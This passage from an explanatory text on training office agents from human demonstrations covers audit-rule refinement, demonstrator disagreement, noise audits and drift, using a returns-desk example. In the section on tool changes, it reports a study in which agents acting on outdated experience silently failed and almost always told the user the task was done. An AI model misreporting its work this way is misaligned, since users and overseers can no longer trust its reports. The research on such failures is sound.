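On a separate set of 139 cases, the draft lowered the share of correct decisions from 82.7% to 74.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 84.2% to 77.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but raised it from 50.4% to 73.2% for Kimi K2.5, the weakest model. Zha and colleagues think the stronger models deferred to the written rules even when their own judgement was better. If so, a company with a strong model should be careful about giving it untested rules.

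### Repairing the rules

The researchers then improved the rules over repeated rounds, in a process similar to that of TEIRESIAS. In each round, a model applied the rules to new cases, and the researchers compared its decisions with the auditors'. They sorted every error into one of three kinds, which the returns desk can illustrate.

| Kind of error | Meaning | At the returns desk |
|---|---|---|
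| MISSING | No rule covers the case | The customer's card has expired |
| WRONG | A rule covers the case but gives the wrong answer | The rules still refund a $40 kettle after 1 March |
| CONFLICT | Two rules give opposite answers | One rule refunds cheap items, and another refuses a customer's third late return |

They grouped errors by cause and wrote one correction for each group. Each correction can break a rule that used to work, so correcting two causes would carry less risk than correcting six errors separately. They also reran earlier cases to see whether the corrections had made anything worse.

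The process took eight rounds and around 70 hours of expert time, and the final document had 62 rules. Accuracy went from 90% in the first round to 70% in the fifth and 100% in the eighth. Each round had only 10 to 20 cases, so one extra error lowers accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and most of these changes could be chance.

The fifth round was still useful, because its errors led the researchers to a convention that neither the recordings nor any document had made clear. The audit system displays the current liability code for a shipment, which a reviewer may have changed minutes earlier. In the third round, the researchers had added a rule to reject an appeal when the code for shared liability appeared. In some cases, that code was there because the reviewer had just reassigned the liability in response to the appeal. The rule therefore used a result of the decision as a reason for it, much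 as the driving model did with the brake light.

Another convention was a "C:" at the start of a reviewer's comment. It meant that the reviewer was reassigning liability, which amounts to approving the appeal, but nobody had written this down. The last one concerned headquarters, which sometimes responded to an appeal by taking a different action from the one requested. The early rules wrongly counted any action as an approval.

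Zha and colleagues' experiment shows that one draft missed these conventions, which is weaker than their claim that no amount of one-shot analysis could have found them. Someone who noticed the "C:" could have quickly learned what it meant by asking an auditor. The loop may be most useful for showing people which question to ask.

The first two conventions help an agent recognise that a reviewer has already approved an appeal, but they don't help it judge when a reviewer should approve one.

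### What the audit results show

The refined rules raised average accuracy on the 111 cases to 78.9%. But the researchers had used those cases to write the corrections, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy on new cases. On 40 new cases, the five models averaged 75.1% with the refined rules and 76.4% with the first draft. The models chose the correct category more often with the refined rules (52.2%) than with the first draft (36.4%).

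On the 139 new cases, Opus did better without rules. The auditors had rejected about 23% of the appeals in that set, so a program that approved everything would score 77.0%. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Zha and colleagues report, rounded to whole cases.

| Opus 4.6 with | Accuracy | Rejections caught, of 32 | Approvals wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
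| No rules | 82.7% | 18 | 10 |
| First draft | 74.1% | 20 | 24 |
| Refined rules | 77.2% | 29 | 28 |
| (Approve everything) | 77.0% | 0 | 0 |

The refined rules score about the same as approving everything, but they make different mistakes. Compared with Opus alone, they correctly reject 11 more appeals and wrongly reject 18 more. They are therefore worth using if a wrongful approval costs the company more than about 1.6 times as much as a wrongful rejection.

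According to a comment in the company's program, staff can re-examine a rejection but can't reverse an approval, which suggests that wrongful approvals are more serious than wrongful rejections. The accuracy figure counts both errors equally, so it can't show whether one is more serious.

In the end, the company used ordinary program code instead of Opus with a rule document. A person turned the rules into 1,193 lines of code and kept improving them for 22 days. The program makes every decision without a language model and approves by default when none of its rules applies. Its headline accuracy is 79.6%, against 69.8% for Opus with the refined rules in its prompt. The program also contains rules added during those 22 days, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using code.

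| Test set | Approve everything | The program | Share of rejections the program caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 993 cases used for tuning | 74.6% | 79.6% | 39% |
| 1,462 new cases | 76.6% | 77.3% | 29% |
| 894 recent cases, partly used for tuning | 74.6% | 76.8% | 34% |
| The 139 cases above | 77.0% | 74.1% | 28% |

The 79.6% comes from the cases used for tuning. On the large set of new cases, the program beat blanket approval by 0.7 points. It still has some value, since it caught about three in ten of the appeals that deserved rejection and blanket approval would catch none. But missing the rest is odd for a company that can't undo an approval.

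One reason is that the code omits a rule in the refined document, which is to reject an appeal if an earlier audit has already settled the point and the person appealing offers no new evidence. The programmer left it out because its effect on the tuning cases was too small to meet the team's threshold. In the set of 139, the program missed 23 rejections, and Opus or an automatically refined version of the rules caught 22 of them.

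The paper describes a 22-day deployment covering 3,349 cases. That figure equals the sum of the first three test sets in the table, but the team drew two of those before the 22 days began. The researchers describe their online validation, which covered five shipments, as preliminary. The evidence therefore comes almost entirely from past cases and doesn't show how the program's decisions turned out for the company or its customers.

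Zha and colleagues also automated the repair loop, using one language model to diagnose the errors and rewrite the rules. Eight rounds cost $5 to $10. On the 139 cases, Opus averaged 80.6% with the automatically refined rules, which was better than its average with the human-refined rules but no better than with no rules. Cheap repair makes it easier to keep a rule document up to date, but there is not yet a reason to give one to a strong model for this decision.

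The loop did better on a public test about *hearsay*, the legal term for certain second-hand statements offered as evidence. Three models averaged 80.7% without rules, 83.9% with a first set of hand-written rules, and 92.2% after people revised the rules twice. Some of the corrections came from studying errors on the test cases, so the final figure is too high by an unknown amount. The automated loop, which used different models and a different split of the cases, lowered the average on the same task by 2.2 points.

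### When the auditor has seen the agent's answer

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with human auditors. In the company's workflow, an auditor sees the agent's recommendation before deciding. Zha and colleagues present the auditors' decisions as a source of correct answers that requires no extra work, since people review every case anyway. But they warn that the recommendation may influence the reviewer, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*.

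A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the agent and an auditor would agree if the auditor decided alone, and let $c$ be the share of the remaining cases in which the auditor gives way to the agent. The measured agreement is then

$$a + (1 - a)\,c$$

If the agent and the auditor would independently agree on 70% of cases and the auditor gives way in a third of the rest, the measured accuracy is 80%. The agent would appear to have improved by ten points even though its decisions had not improved. Nobody knows the value of $c$ for this company. It could be close to zero, but even a small value would add more to the measured accuracy than the program's 0.7-point advantage over approving everything.

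Anchoring also weakens the repair loop. If an auditor accepts a bad recommendation, it is recorded as a correct decision. The people who sort errors into MISSING, WRONG and CONFLICT never see the error, and when they test a later correction against past cases, they treat the bad decision as one to preserve. Over time the rules and the auditors' decisions could converge, which would raise measured accuracy without fixing these errors.

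The researchers suggest having some auditors decide without seeing the recommendation. A company could do this for one case in twenty with little extra work, because the auditors review the cases anyway. Having two auditors decide each of these cases independently would be even more useful. The researchers found that about 40% of the refined rules' remaining errors were cases where the correct answer was ambiguous. Another round of repair can't fix those errors, but comparing the two auditors' decisions would show how many such cases auditors disagree on.

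## When demonstrators contradict one another

Having two auditors decide the same appeals would show the delivery company how often they disagree, but not why. A company needs to know why before training an agent, because a method that handles people's mistakes well can do real damage when their goals differ.

### Five reasons for disagreement

Some disagreement is random. A clerk might refund a $40 kettle on Monday, refuse to refund an identical one on Friday, and be unable to explain the difference. The agent should do what the clerk usually does. Plain behaviour cloning matches how often each action appears in the recordings, so it would reproduce the occasional refusals too. An agent that always takes its most probable action will avoid them, as long as they are the minority.

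Clerks may also use different methods that work equally well. Clerk A looks up an order by its number and clerk B by the customer's surname, and both reach the same page. The agent can use either method, but it has to use the same one for the whole lookup. If it clicks on the order-number box, as clerk A would, and then types a surname, as clerk B would, it finds nothing.

Contradictions are harder to resolve when demonstrators have different aims. Clerk A may refund a late return at once to keep the queue short, while clerk B asks for the item first so that nobody keeps both the goods and the money. Each may do an excellent job by their own standard. Somebody at the shop has to choose which approach the agent should follow. The agent shouldn't average the two or follow the one that appears more often in the recordings, because frequency depends mostly on who worked more shifts.

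Clerks also differ in skill. Suppose a new clerk, D, refunds a late return without noticing that the receipt is for a different kettle. D would agree that this was a mistake if someone pointed it out. The agent should learn to handle such cases from the other clerks, although D may be better than they are at something else.

Finally, some contradictions come from hidden context. Clerk C seems to contradict herself because the recordings lack the supervisor's answers, and recording those answers would fix this. Recordings from before and after the limit changed on 1 March also contradict each other, but their dates explain why.

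A single disagreement can fit several of these explanations. If clerk B asks for the kettle back, the trace would be the same whether clerk B cares more about losses than clerk A does or is unaware that the return postage costs the shop more than a used kettle is worth.

### Giving several people the same case

Ordinary recordings are poor evidence of why clerks disagree because the clerks rarely handle the same case. Clerk B may look strict only because clerk B's customers had weaker claims. The shop can rule this out by giving every clerk the same few written cases, then repeating them some weeks later.

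In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such a test a *noise audit*, where noise means unwanted variation in judgements that ought to agree. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman traced his interest in noise to an experiment at an insurance company. The company made up routine cases for its underwriters, the staff who set premiums. Its executives hadn't known they had a problem, but two underwriters picked at random differed by about 50% on average, five times as much as expected, according to an interview with Kahneman and Sibony in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*.

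Judges also disagree with one another. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years.

Suppose the shop describes two late returns, a kettle and a lamp that each cost $40, and asks the clerks at the returns desk how much of the price they would refund. It asks them again later, with other cases mixed in so that nobody recognises these two. The answers below are invented.

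| | Kettle, first time | Kettle, second time | Lamp, first time | Lamp, second time | Clerk's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A | $40 | $36 | $20 | $24 | $30 |
| Clerk B | $12 | $16 | $24 | $20 | $18 |
| Clerk C | $6 | $10 | $6 | $2 | $6 |
| Average | $19.33 | $20.67 | $16.67 | $15.33 | $18 |

Over both rounds, the six answers for each item average $20 for the kettle and $16 for the lamp.

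The average squared distance between an answer and the average for its case is 124. This is the exact sum of three parts, and strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the names that Kahneman and his co-authors use for them.

| Kind of noise | Meaning | Size here |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Some clerks are more generous than others overall | 96 |
| Pattern | A clerk is unusually generous or strict about one particular case | 24 |
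| Occasion | The same clerk answers the same case differently on another day | 4 |

For level noise, the clerks' averages differ from the overall average of $18 by $12, $0 and $12, so the mean square is 96. For pattern noise, clerk A is $12 more generous than average and so would be expected to offer $32 for the kettle and $28 for the lamp. Clerk A's actual averages are $38 and $22, each $6 off. Clerk B is also $6 off on both items and clerk C isn't off on either, so the mean square is 24. For occasion noise, every answer differs by $2 from the clerk's own average for that item, so the mean square is 4.

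Chance therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation in this example, so a method that only corrects for slips would leave nearly all of it. A real audit would need many more cases and repeats, because a few chance answers can easily look like a stable difference.

The audit also helps reveal hidden context, since every clerk gets the same file. If clerks who disagree at work agree in the audit, the disagreement probably came from something the recordings lack. Clerk C might also refuse to answer without phoning the supervisor, which would be just as informative. Differences between equally good methods mostly don't appear in the audit, because the shop asks for a result, not the clicks that lead to it.

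Differences in aims or skill can each produce level and pattern noise, so the shop needs more evidence to tell which is the cause. It could tell clerk B what return postage costs. If clerk B then stops asking for cheap kettles, the cause was missing knowledge. Otherwise, it was more likely a different aim. Managers' performance ratings are a weak guide to skill. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a rating relates to actual performance.

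### When an agent mixes two clerks

Suppose the audit shows that clerks A and B consistently differ, and the shop trains one agent on both anyway. Clerk A sends the money and asks for nothing back, while clerk B holds the money and sends a return label. If each clerk handles half the cases and the agent decides independently whether to send the money and whether to send a label, it produces all four combinations equally often.

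| | Sends a return label | Sends no label |
|---|---|---|
| Pays now | 25% | 25% (clerk A) |
| Holds the money | 25% (clerk B) | 25% |

A quarter of customers get neither a refund nor a way to earn one, an outcome that neither clerk would have given them. In general, if clerk A handles a share $p$ of the cases, this happens to a share $p(1-p)$ of customers. Even when clerk A handles 90% of the cases, it happens to 9% of customers.

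An agent that keeps a record of its first choice avoids this. In the recordings, a label always follows a decision to hold the money, so a model with that decision in its context will predict the label. Language-model agents normally keep such a record.

The remedy fails when the record of earlier decisions is lost. If the agent holds the money on Tuesday and a new run takes over the case on Friday without a note of that decision, the new run chooses independently of the first. Consistency within a case also doesn't make the treatment fair. Two customers with identical kettles can still get different answers, because the agent picks an answer at random for each case.

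### Worse on every aim

Random choice can also be a bad policy overall. In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) study experts who share the same aims but weigh them differently. They assume that each expert's policy is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other policy does better on one aim without doing worse on another. The set of these policies is the *Pareto front*.

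Behaviour cloning on the experts' pooled data can provably produce a policy that does worse on every aim than some other policy, even with infinite data. The proof needs only one situation and three possible actions. The scores below come from the proof, and the returns-desk responses are added for illustration.

| Response to a late return | Convenience for the customer | Protection against loss |
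|---|---|---|
| Refund at once (clerk A) | 1 | 0 |
| Refund when the item arrives (clerk B) | 0 | 1 |
| Clone of both clerks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refund when the courier scans the parcel (neither clerk) | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Half the recordings show clerk A's response and half show clerk B's, so the clone chooses each response half the time and averages 0.5 on both aims. Waiting for the courier's scan would score higher on both. More recordings wouldn't help, because the clone already chooses each response as often as the clerks did, and neither clerk ever waited for the scan. Remembering earlier choices wouldn't help either, since there is only one choice to make.

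The theorem shows only that pooling can fail. If a single weighting of the aims makes both clerks' policies optimal, any mixture of their choices is also optimal under that weighting. Pooling is risky when no such weighting exists, which seems likely when one clerk gives kettles away and the other never does.

### Splitting the data only where the clerks differ

Another option is to train a separate agent on each clerk. This avoids mixing their aims, but it wastes data, because the clerks do most of the job the same way. Clerk B's agent would have to learn even shared steps, such as opening an order, from clerk B's recordings alone.

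Sheebaelhamd and colleagues propose a compromise called MA-BC (Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning). It works in three steps:

1. Find every situation in which two experts took different actions.
2. Put the data from all the other situations into a common pool.
3. Train one policy per expert, on the common pool plus that expert's own data.

For each expert, they bound how far another policy could improve on the learned one on every aim at once. The bound is

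$$\frac{1}{e(1-\gamma)^2}\left(C\,\frac{\text{agreed situations}}{N} + \frac{\text{disputed situations}}{N_{\text{own}}}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of recorded steps from all the experts, and $N_{\text{own}}$ is the number from this expert. $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later results, and $e$ is about 2.718. $C$ is small when the pooled recordings cover the situations this expert meets.

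Suppose the job has 200 situations, the clerks disagree about 10, and each of three clerks supplies 1,000 steps. If they all meet the same mix of cases, $C$ is 1 and the bracket is $190/3000 + 10/1000$, or about 0.073. Training on one clerk alone gives $200/1000$, or 0.2. If only clerk B sees some of the 190 undisputed situations, $C$ rises to 3 and training on all three clerks loses its advantage.

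In three simulated grid worlds, including one where a submarine trades time against the value of treasure, pooled cloning never reached the Pareto front, however much data it had. Separate cloning reached it, and MA-BC did so with less data. Each test used two artificial experts, each pursuing a single aim, so the results confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about office work.

The assumptions are hard for a shop to meet. Every clerk has to be optimal for some weighting of the aims, which excludes clerk D and anyone who makes slips. A single wrong click can make a situation the clerks agree on look disputed and remove it from the common pool. The method also has to recognise when two clerks are in the same situation, which is easy on a grid but not with office screens, which rarely match exactly. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues offer a version that pools similar situations, but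 they have no guarantee for it. In a simulated drone task, loose pooling helped when data were scarce and did harm when they were plentiful.

MA-BC also requires each recording to be labeled with the person who made it. A company that removes names to protect its staff would have to use another version, which attributes two disputed choices to the same expert if they occur in the same recording. With three or more experts, this version works only if no two of them make the same choice in any disputed situation, so it would fail if two clerks agreed and a third did not.

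### Treating variation as error

A different approach assumes that all the demonstrators are trying to teach the same thing and that the differences in what they do are mistakes. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) takes this approach with a method called Counter-BC, which lets the model learn actions that nobody performed but that are close to the recorded ones.

In the audit, clerk B offered $12 and $16 for the kettle. If the model may move each answer by up to $2, a steady offer of $14 explains both. Counter-BC favours such explanations by training the model to be confident while staying near the data. It minimises

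$$-\sum_{(s,a)}\;\sum_{a' \text{ near } a} \hat{\pi}_\theta(a' \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s)$$

The outer sum covers the recorded pairs of situation $s$ and action $a$, and the inner sum covers actions $a'$ within a chosen distance of $a$. The term $\pi_\theta(a' \mid s)$ is the model's probability for $a'$, and $\hat{\pi}_\theta$ is that probability rescaled so that the probabilities of the nearby actions add up to 1. If the distance is zero, only the recorded action remains and the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning.

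Sagheb and Losey had 20 people demonstrate three simulated tasks and also used existing recordings of six people moving a can with a robot arm. Counter-BC improved on plain cloning's performance by 10% at driving through an intersection, 39% at balancing a pole, 21% at moving the can and 2,370% in a car-racing game. The last figure suggests that plain cloning barely got the car round the track.

The same 20 people then each recorded two minutes of play to teach a real robot arm air hockey. Across 50 rounds of training per method, Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than plain cloning and two other methods for imperfect data. In further tests with artificial errors, it did best except when the demonstrator was usually perfect and occasionally acted at random. In that case, a method that follows the most common action sometimes did better.

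These results are good, but all 20 people had the same goal, which was to hit the puck. Sagheb and Losey warn that if demonstrators have different goals, the method would probably settle on one and drop the rest. That would suit the shop if the demonstrators only had different, equally good ways to find an order, since the agent needs just one. If they had different goals, the choice between them should be the shop's, but the agent would learn one without the shop having chosen it, and perhaps without anyone noticing.

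A large distance can also lead the model to combine different clerks' answers. If it may move each answer by $14, an offer of $26 fits everything that clerks A and B said about the kettle, although neither came close to offering it. Distance is also not a useful measure for many office actions. "Approve" and "Reject" may be neighbouring buttons, so a click close to the recorded one can mean the opposite.

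### Estimating who is skilled

If the clerks share an aim but differ in skill, the agent should give more weight to the better ones. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) present LEOS-IL, a method for estimating who they are without anyone grading the recordings. It treats each person's data as a mixture of one good policy and one poor policy. The two policies are the same for everyone, so people differ only in expertise, defined as the share of their recorded steps that come from the good policy.

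The method trains a model to predict who produced each step. Steps that come mostly from the same few people get similar scores, so the model can sort all the steps into two groups. The method then calculates the share of each person's steps that fall into the good group, uses these shares to improve the scores, and repeats. Afterwards, an agent practises in a simulator with the scores as its reward, while the method keeps revising them.

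The recordings don't show which of the two groups is the good one. The minus signs in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof create a similar ambiguity, but here an expert can resolve it by checking a few steps. If most of the labels on those steps are wrong, the method swaps all the labels. Pan and colleagues used five checks and found that a single check worked about as well.

The experiments used six artificial demonstrators for each task rather than human ones. Each mixed steps from a fully trained policy with steps from an early, clumsy version of it. In one test, the share of good steps ranged from 10% to 90%. The method estimated these shares almost perfectly, and its agent earned at least twice the reward of every competing method that also lacked labels.

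In a harder test, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's steps were good. The table gives the average rewards for four simulated bodies learning to move.

| Task | LEOS-IL | Best rival without labels | Method given only the good steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,932 | 1,473 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,335 | 3,976 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 195 | 49 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 2,962 | 1,140 | 3,533 |

Practice in the simulator was important here. In Walker2d, only 43% of the steps the method first labelled good were actually good, compared with 92% after practice. A shop can't let an agent practise on its customers, so it would need a realistic simulation of its returns desk.

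During practice the method keeps a fixed fraction of the data as its best examples, and the researchers also helped it by setting that fraction to the true share of good steps. When they doubled the fraction in the harder Ant test, the reward fell from 5,932 to 1,757. Halving it did almost no harm, so guessing low is safer for a company that doesn't know the true share.

The artificial demonstrators also fit the method's assumptions exactly because they all make the same kind of mistake, while real clerks make different kinds. The method restarts whenever its estimates of expertise are nearly equal, so it can't identify a group of clerks as about equally skilled.

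The method could go badly wrong if clerks A and B have different aims. Their work would probably form two groups, and the method would treat one clerk as skilled and the other as incompetent. Which clerk was treated as skilled would depend on who served as the expert. The head of customer service might pick clerk A's refunds and the finance manager might pick clerk B's, and both would think they were only checking data quality.

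### Choosing the aim

None of these methods can determine what the shop's goal should be. Counter-BC and LEOS-IL assume there is one right way to do the job. MA-BC keeps the clerks' aims separate, but it returns one policy per clerk and doesn't choose between them. It also wouldn't discover the courier option, because no clerk demonstrated it.

The shop may not need to remove every difference. Kahneman defines noise as "variability where you don't want it", according to The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, and accepts that diversity of opinion is sometimes valuable. The shop might let clerks greet customers however they like but insist that two customers with the same complaint about a late kettle get the same answer.

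The first step of MA-BC is useful even if a company never trains an agent with it, because it produces a list of situations that the clerks handle differently. After removing slips and differences of method, the shop could ask its managers to decide the remaining cases, and show them options that no clerk has tried. Making ten such decisions would take much less work than writing a complete procedure for late returns. If the finance manager and the head of customer service still disagree about the kettle, someone with authority over both has to decide, and more recordings of the clerks won't resolve the disagreement.

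## When recorded practice is out of date or was wrong

Suppose the managers settle the disagreement about late returns and all three clerks follow their decision. The new recordings are consistent, so an agent can learn from them without mixing different people's aims. It may still learn the wrong thing, because people can agree on a practice that no longer works or that they should never have adopted.

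| What went wrong | At the returns desk | Was the recorded action right at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool changed | An update to the payment program reverses its priority codes, so "1" now means "least urgent" | Yes |
| The rule changed | The limit for late refunds falls from $50 to $30 | Yes |
| Knowledge advanced | The shop learns that damaged batteries can catch fire when customers post them back | Competent people thought so |
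| The practice was wrong from the start | Clerks ask for proof of identity only from customers with foreign names | No |

*Drift* is a change over time in tools, rules or cases that makes earlier demonstrations wrong. New knowledge can also make them wrong. (In Snook's practical drift, by contrast, people gradually depart from a rule that stays the same.) If a practice was wrong from the start, there was no drift, and the oldest recordings are no better than the newest.

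### Why old records can't reveal the problem

A test on held-out cases measures how often an agent matches the clerks, so an agent that has perfectly learned an outdated practice gets full marks. If the recordings span a change in practice, an outdated agent can even score higher than a correct one. Suppose the shop has clerk A's records for the ten months before 1 March and the two months after, and late returns arrive at a steady rate. Of the late returns priced between $30 and $50, 83% follow the old $50 limit. An agent that still uses $50 matches clerk A on 83% of these cases, and one that correctly uses $30 matches on 17%. If these cases make up a tenth of late returns and both agents match clerk A on the rest, the outdated agent scores 98.3% overall and the correct one 91.7%.

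Testing on April's cases alone would reverse that ranking, so it makes sense to hold out the most recent cases for testing instead of a random sample. But this helps only if the clerks have changed what they do. If they have always asked only some customers for identification, April's records will show the same habit as last July's. Records also can't show how well an agent will work with software that changed after the recording ended.

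### When the tool changes

A change to a tool is easier to deal with if the old way of using it produces an error. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when the old way still appears to work.

Researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail program, each in two versions that differed in one detail. One version of the calendar has a field called "attendees" for the people invited to a meeting, and the other calls it "guests". If an agent fills in "attendees" when the field is called "guests", the calendar accepts the request but stores a meeting with nobody in it. Other changes altered what a number means, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. The same inconsistency exists in real software such as the to-do app Todoist, where priority 1 is the highest in one interface and the lowest in another.

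In the main experiment, an agent completed one task and then got a similar one, on either the same version or the other. For comparison, some agents got only the second task. The experiment used six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and the whole study had over 12,000 runs. The documentation was either complete or gave only a value's range, such as 1 to 4, without explaining what each end meant.

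| Documentation | Success without experience | With valid experience | With outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience had to guess, but they still did much better than agents with outdated experience. When it was complete, a single search would have found the correct usage, but at most 6% of experienced agents looked it up before their first change. One agent noticed that a field was missing from the tool's current definition but used the field anyway because the tool had accepted it before.

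In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and outdated experience, the agent told the user that the task was done, so a manager who relied on the agents' reports would have seen almost no sign of the failures.

These agents were reusing their own past actions, not demonstrations by people. The models were also smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers deliberately made every change silent. So the percentages don't predict how often an agent trained on clerks' recordings would fail after an update. The failure seems likely to affect skill files too, because it also occurred when agents saved notes or reusable scripts for later sessions. Outdated experience lowered the success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points there, compared with 53 when the earlier task was still in the conversation.

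In another experiment, which is closer to using a demonstration, the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves. In one version, they ended it with a check of what the program had stored. Agents given that version copied the check as well as the outdated action, and 88% succeeded, compared with 58% when the researchers left out the check and 46% when the agents had their own earlier task as history. A recording of a clerk reopening an order to make sure the refund went through may therefore teach the agent something valuable, which would be lost if an editor cut that step to shorten the recording.

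When the documentation was complete, notifying the agents that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read the documentation raised success to 99% when the instruction came with the request, but lowered it to 29% when it was in the standing instructions. When the documentation was incomplete, success was 25% even with the instruction in the request, because the documentation didn't contain the answer.

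Telling agents to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch worked better across the two settings. It raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but took more than twice as many model calls as a run with valid experience. Checking afterwards may be too late for a refund, because discovering that the wrong customer was paid doesn't recover the money.

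### Learning more than one version

Training an agent's weights can also tie it to one version of a tool. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six designs from different periods of the web, and kept the tasks the same across designs. The table gives the success rates of Qwen-3 4B, a small model, on each design.

| Training | Version 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (modern) | 6 (minimal) |
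|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 only | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest design alone improved performance slightly on the two oldest designs and reduced it on the other four. Training on five designs helped even on version 6, which the model had not been trained on. It also used about five times as many runs, so the variety of designs may not explain the whole gain. But in a separate test with plain behaviour cloning, adding more runs from a single design soon stopped helping.

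All these agents were weak compared with people, who completed about 97% of the tasks. The training runs came from a stronger agent, not from people, but Ishmam and Marino's method of producing them could be useful to a company. People corrected a plan for each task once, in terms that didn't depend on the design, and the stronger agent then carried out the plan on every version. A clerk's recording could supply a similar plan: find the order, confirm the purchase date, pay the refund. When the shop's software changed, an agent could produce new training runs from the plan without anyone recording the clerks again.

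*UI-Mate* (2026), a report from a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes an agent that learns to depart from a demonstration when it doesn't match what is on the screen. The system turns a recording into a list of subtasks, each with a goal and a way to tell when it is finished, and leaves out the coordinates of the clicks. In most training examples, the demonstration matches the screen. In others, the agent has to correct steps that don't match or ignore a demonstration that is entirely irrelevant. The team also removed minor actions from the training demonstrations, so the agent had to work them out from the screen.

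On 30 tasks, a demonstration raised the agent's average score from 40.3% to 65.8%. The team chose tasks that the agent failed without a demonstration but a stronger agent could do, which favours a large gain. Scores still fell on four tasks, and the team suggests that a demonstration can do harm if the agent misapplies it or if it conflicts with the current screen. Each task came with a demonstration of that same task, so the result doesn't show how well the training protects against an outdated demonstration.

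### When the rule changes

The shop may change its refund rules while the payment program stays the same. Clerk A's recordings from before 1 March still show correctly how to pay a refund, but they also show refunds for $40 kettles that the shop no longer allows.

A clone whose input doesn't show when each case happened will refund 83% of late returns between $30 and $50, the same share as in the records. An agent that always takes its most probable action will refund all of them. If the shop keeps every record and retrains each month, that agent will keep applying the old limit until the new cases outnumber the old, ten months after the change. Including the date in the model's input could help, but the model would have to learn from two months of cases that the limit changed on 1 March.

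The shop could simply delete everything recorded before that day. It could also keep the old records but give them less weight in training. A common way to do this is to choose a *half-life* $h$ and give a record of age $t$ the weight

$$w(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

With a half-life of two months, a case from today has a weight of 1, a case from two months ago has a weight of one half, and a case from eight months ago has a weight of one sixteenth. At the end of April, the new limit's share of the total weight among the affected cases is

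$$\frac{1 - 2^{-2/2}}{1 - 2^{-12/2}} = \frac{0.5}{0.984} \approx 51\%$$

So the clone would still wrongly refund about half of these customers. The new limit's share would rise to about 76% after four months and 88% after six.

A shorter half-life phases out the old limit faster but discards more information about everything else. Statisticians measure this loss with the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which is the number of equally weighted records that would estimate an average just as precisely. The table gives it in months of records.

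| Treatment of the twelve months of records | Weight of the new limit, $30–$50 cases | Effective size of the records for other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything equally | 17% | 12 months |
| Halve the weight every two months | 51% | 5.6 months |
| Halve the weight every half-month | 94% | 1.4 months |
| Delete everything before 1 March | 100% | 2 months |
| Delete only affected cases before 1 March | 100% | 12 months |

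If the shop knows the date of the change, deleting the old records is better than the shorter half-life on both counts. But deleting all of them can remove every example of a rare case. Suppose two customers with expired cards came in at random times during the year. The chance that both came before 1 March is $(10/12)^2$, or 69%, and the deletion would then leave the agent with no example of the bank transfer form.

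Deleting only the affected cases avoids most of this loss, although someone has to work out which cases the change affects. If one of the expired cards belonged to a customer with a $40 kettle, clerk A's decision to refund her is now wrong, but the recording still shows how to fill in the form. In behaviour cloning, the training objective is a sum over recorded steps, so the shop can leave out the decision step and keep the steps on the form.

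Age weighting is more useful when a change has no clear date. If customers gradually start returning more electronics and fewer clothes, for example, no single day separates good records from bad ones. The shop could then give recent cases more weight but exempt rare cases from the weighting.

A skill file seems easier to correct because someone can change "$50" to "$30", but they first have to know that the line is there. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, studied the instructions and notes that three AI tools used every day in his own document collection. He tested whether language models could find 47 outdated statements that he had already corrected in a later version. The best model found about half in a single pass.

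Across nine passes by three models, the audits found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current document, but just two of the five that only the history of changes could reveal. The returns desk has the second, harder kind of problem, because its written procedure never contained a limit that could contradict an old "$50" in a skill file. The skill file would be safer if it directed the agent to look up the limit in one place, where a manager keeps it current.

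### When knowledge advances

Managers know when they change a limit, but they may not hear about a new finding that an accepted practice is harmful. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because patients with these beats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the beats, and it was reasonable to expect them to save lives too.

*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports a trial that tested this belief. In it, 1,498 patients whose extra beats had already responded to treatment were randomly assigned one of two such drugs or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

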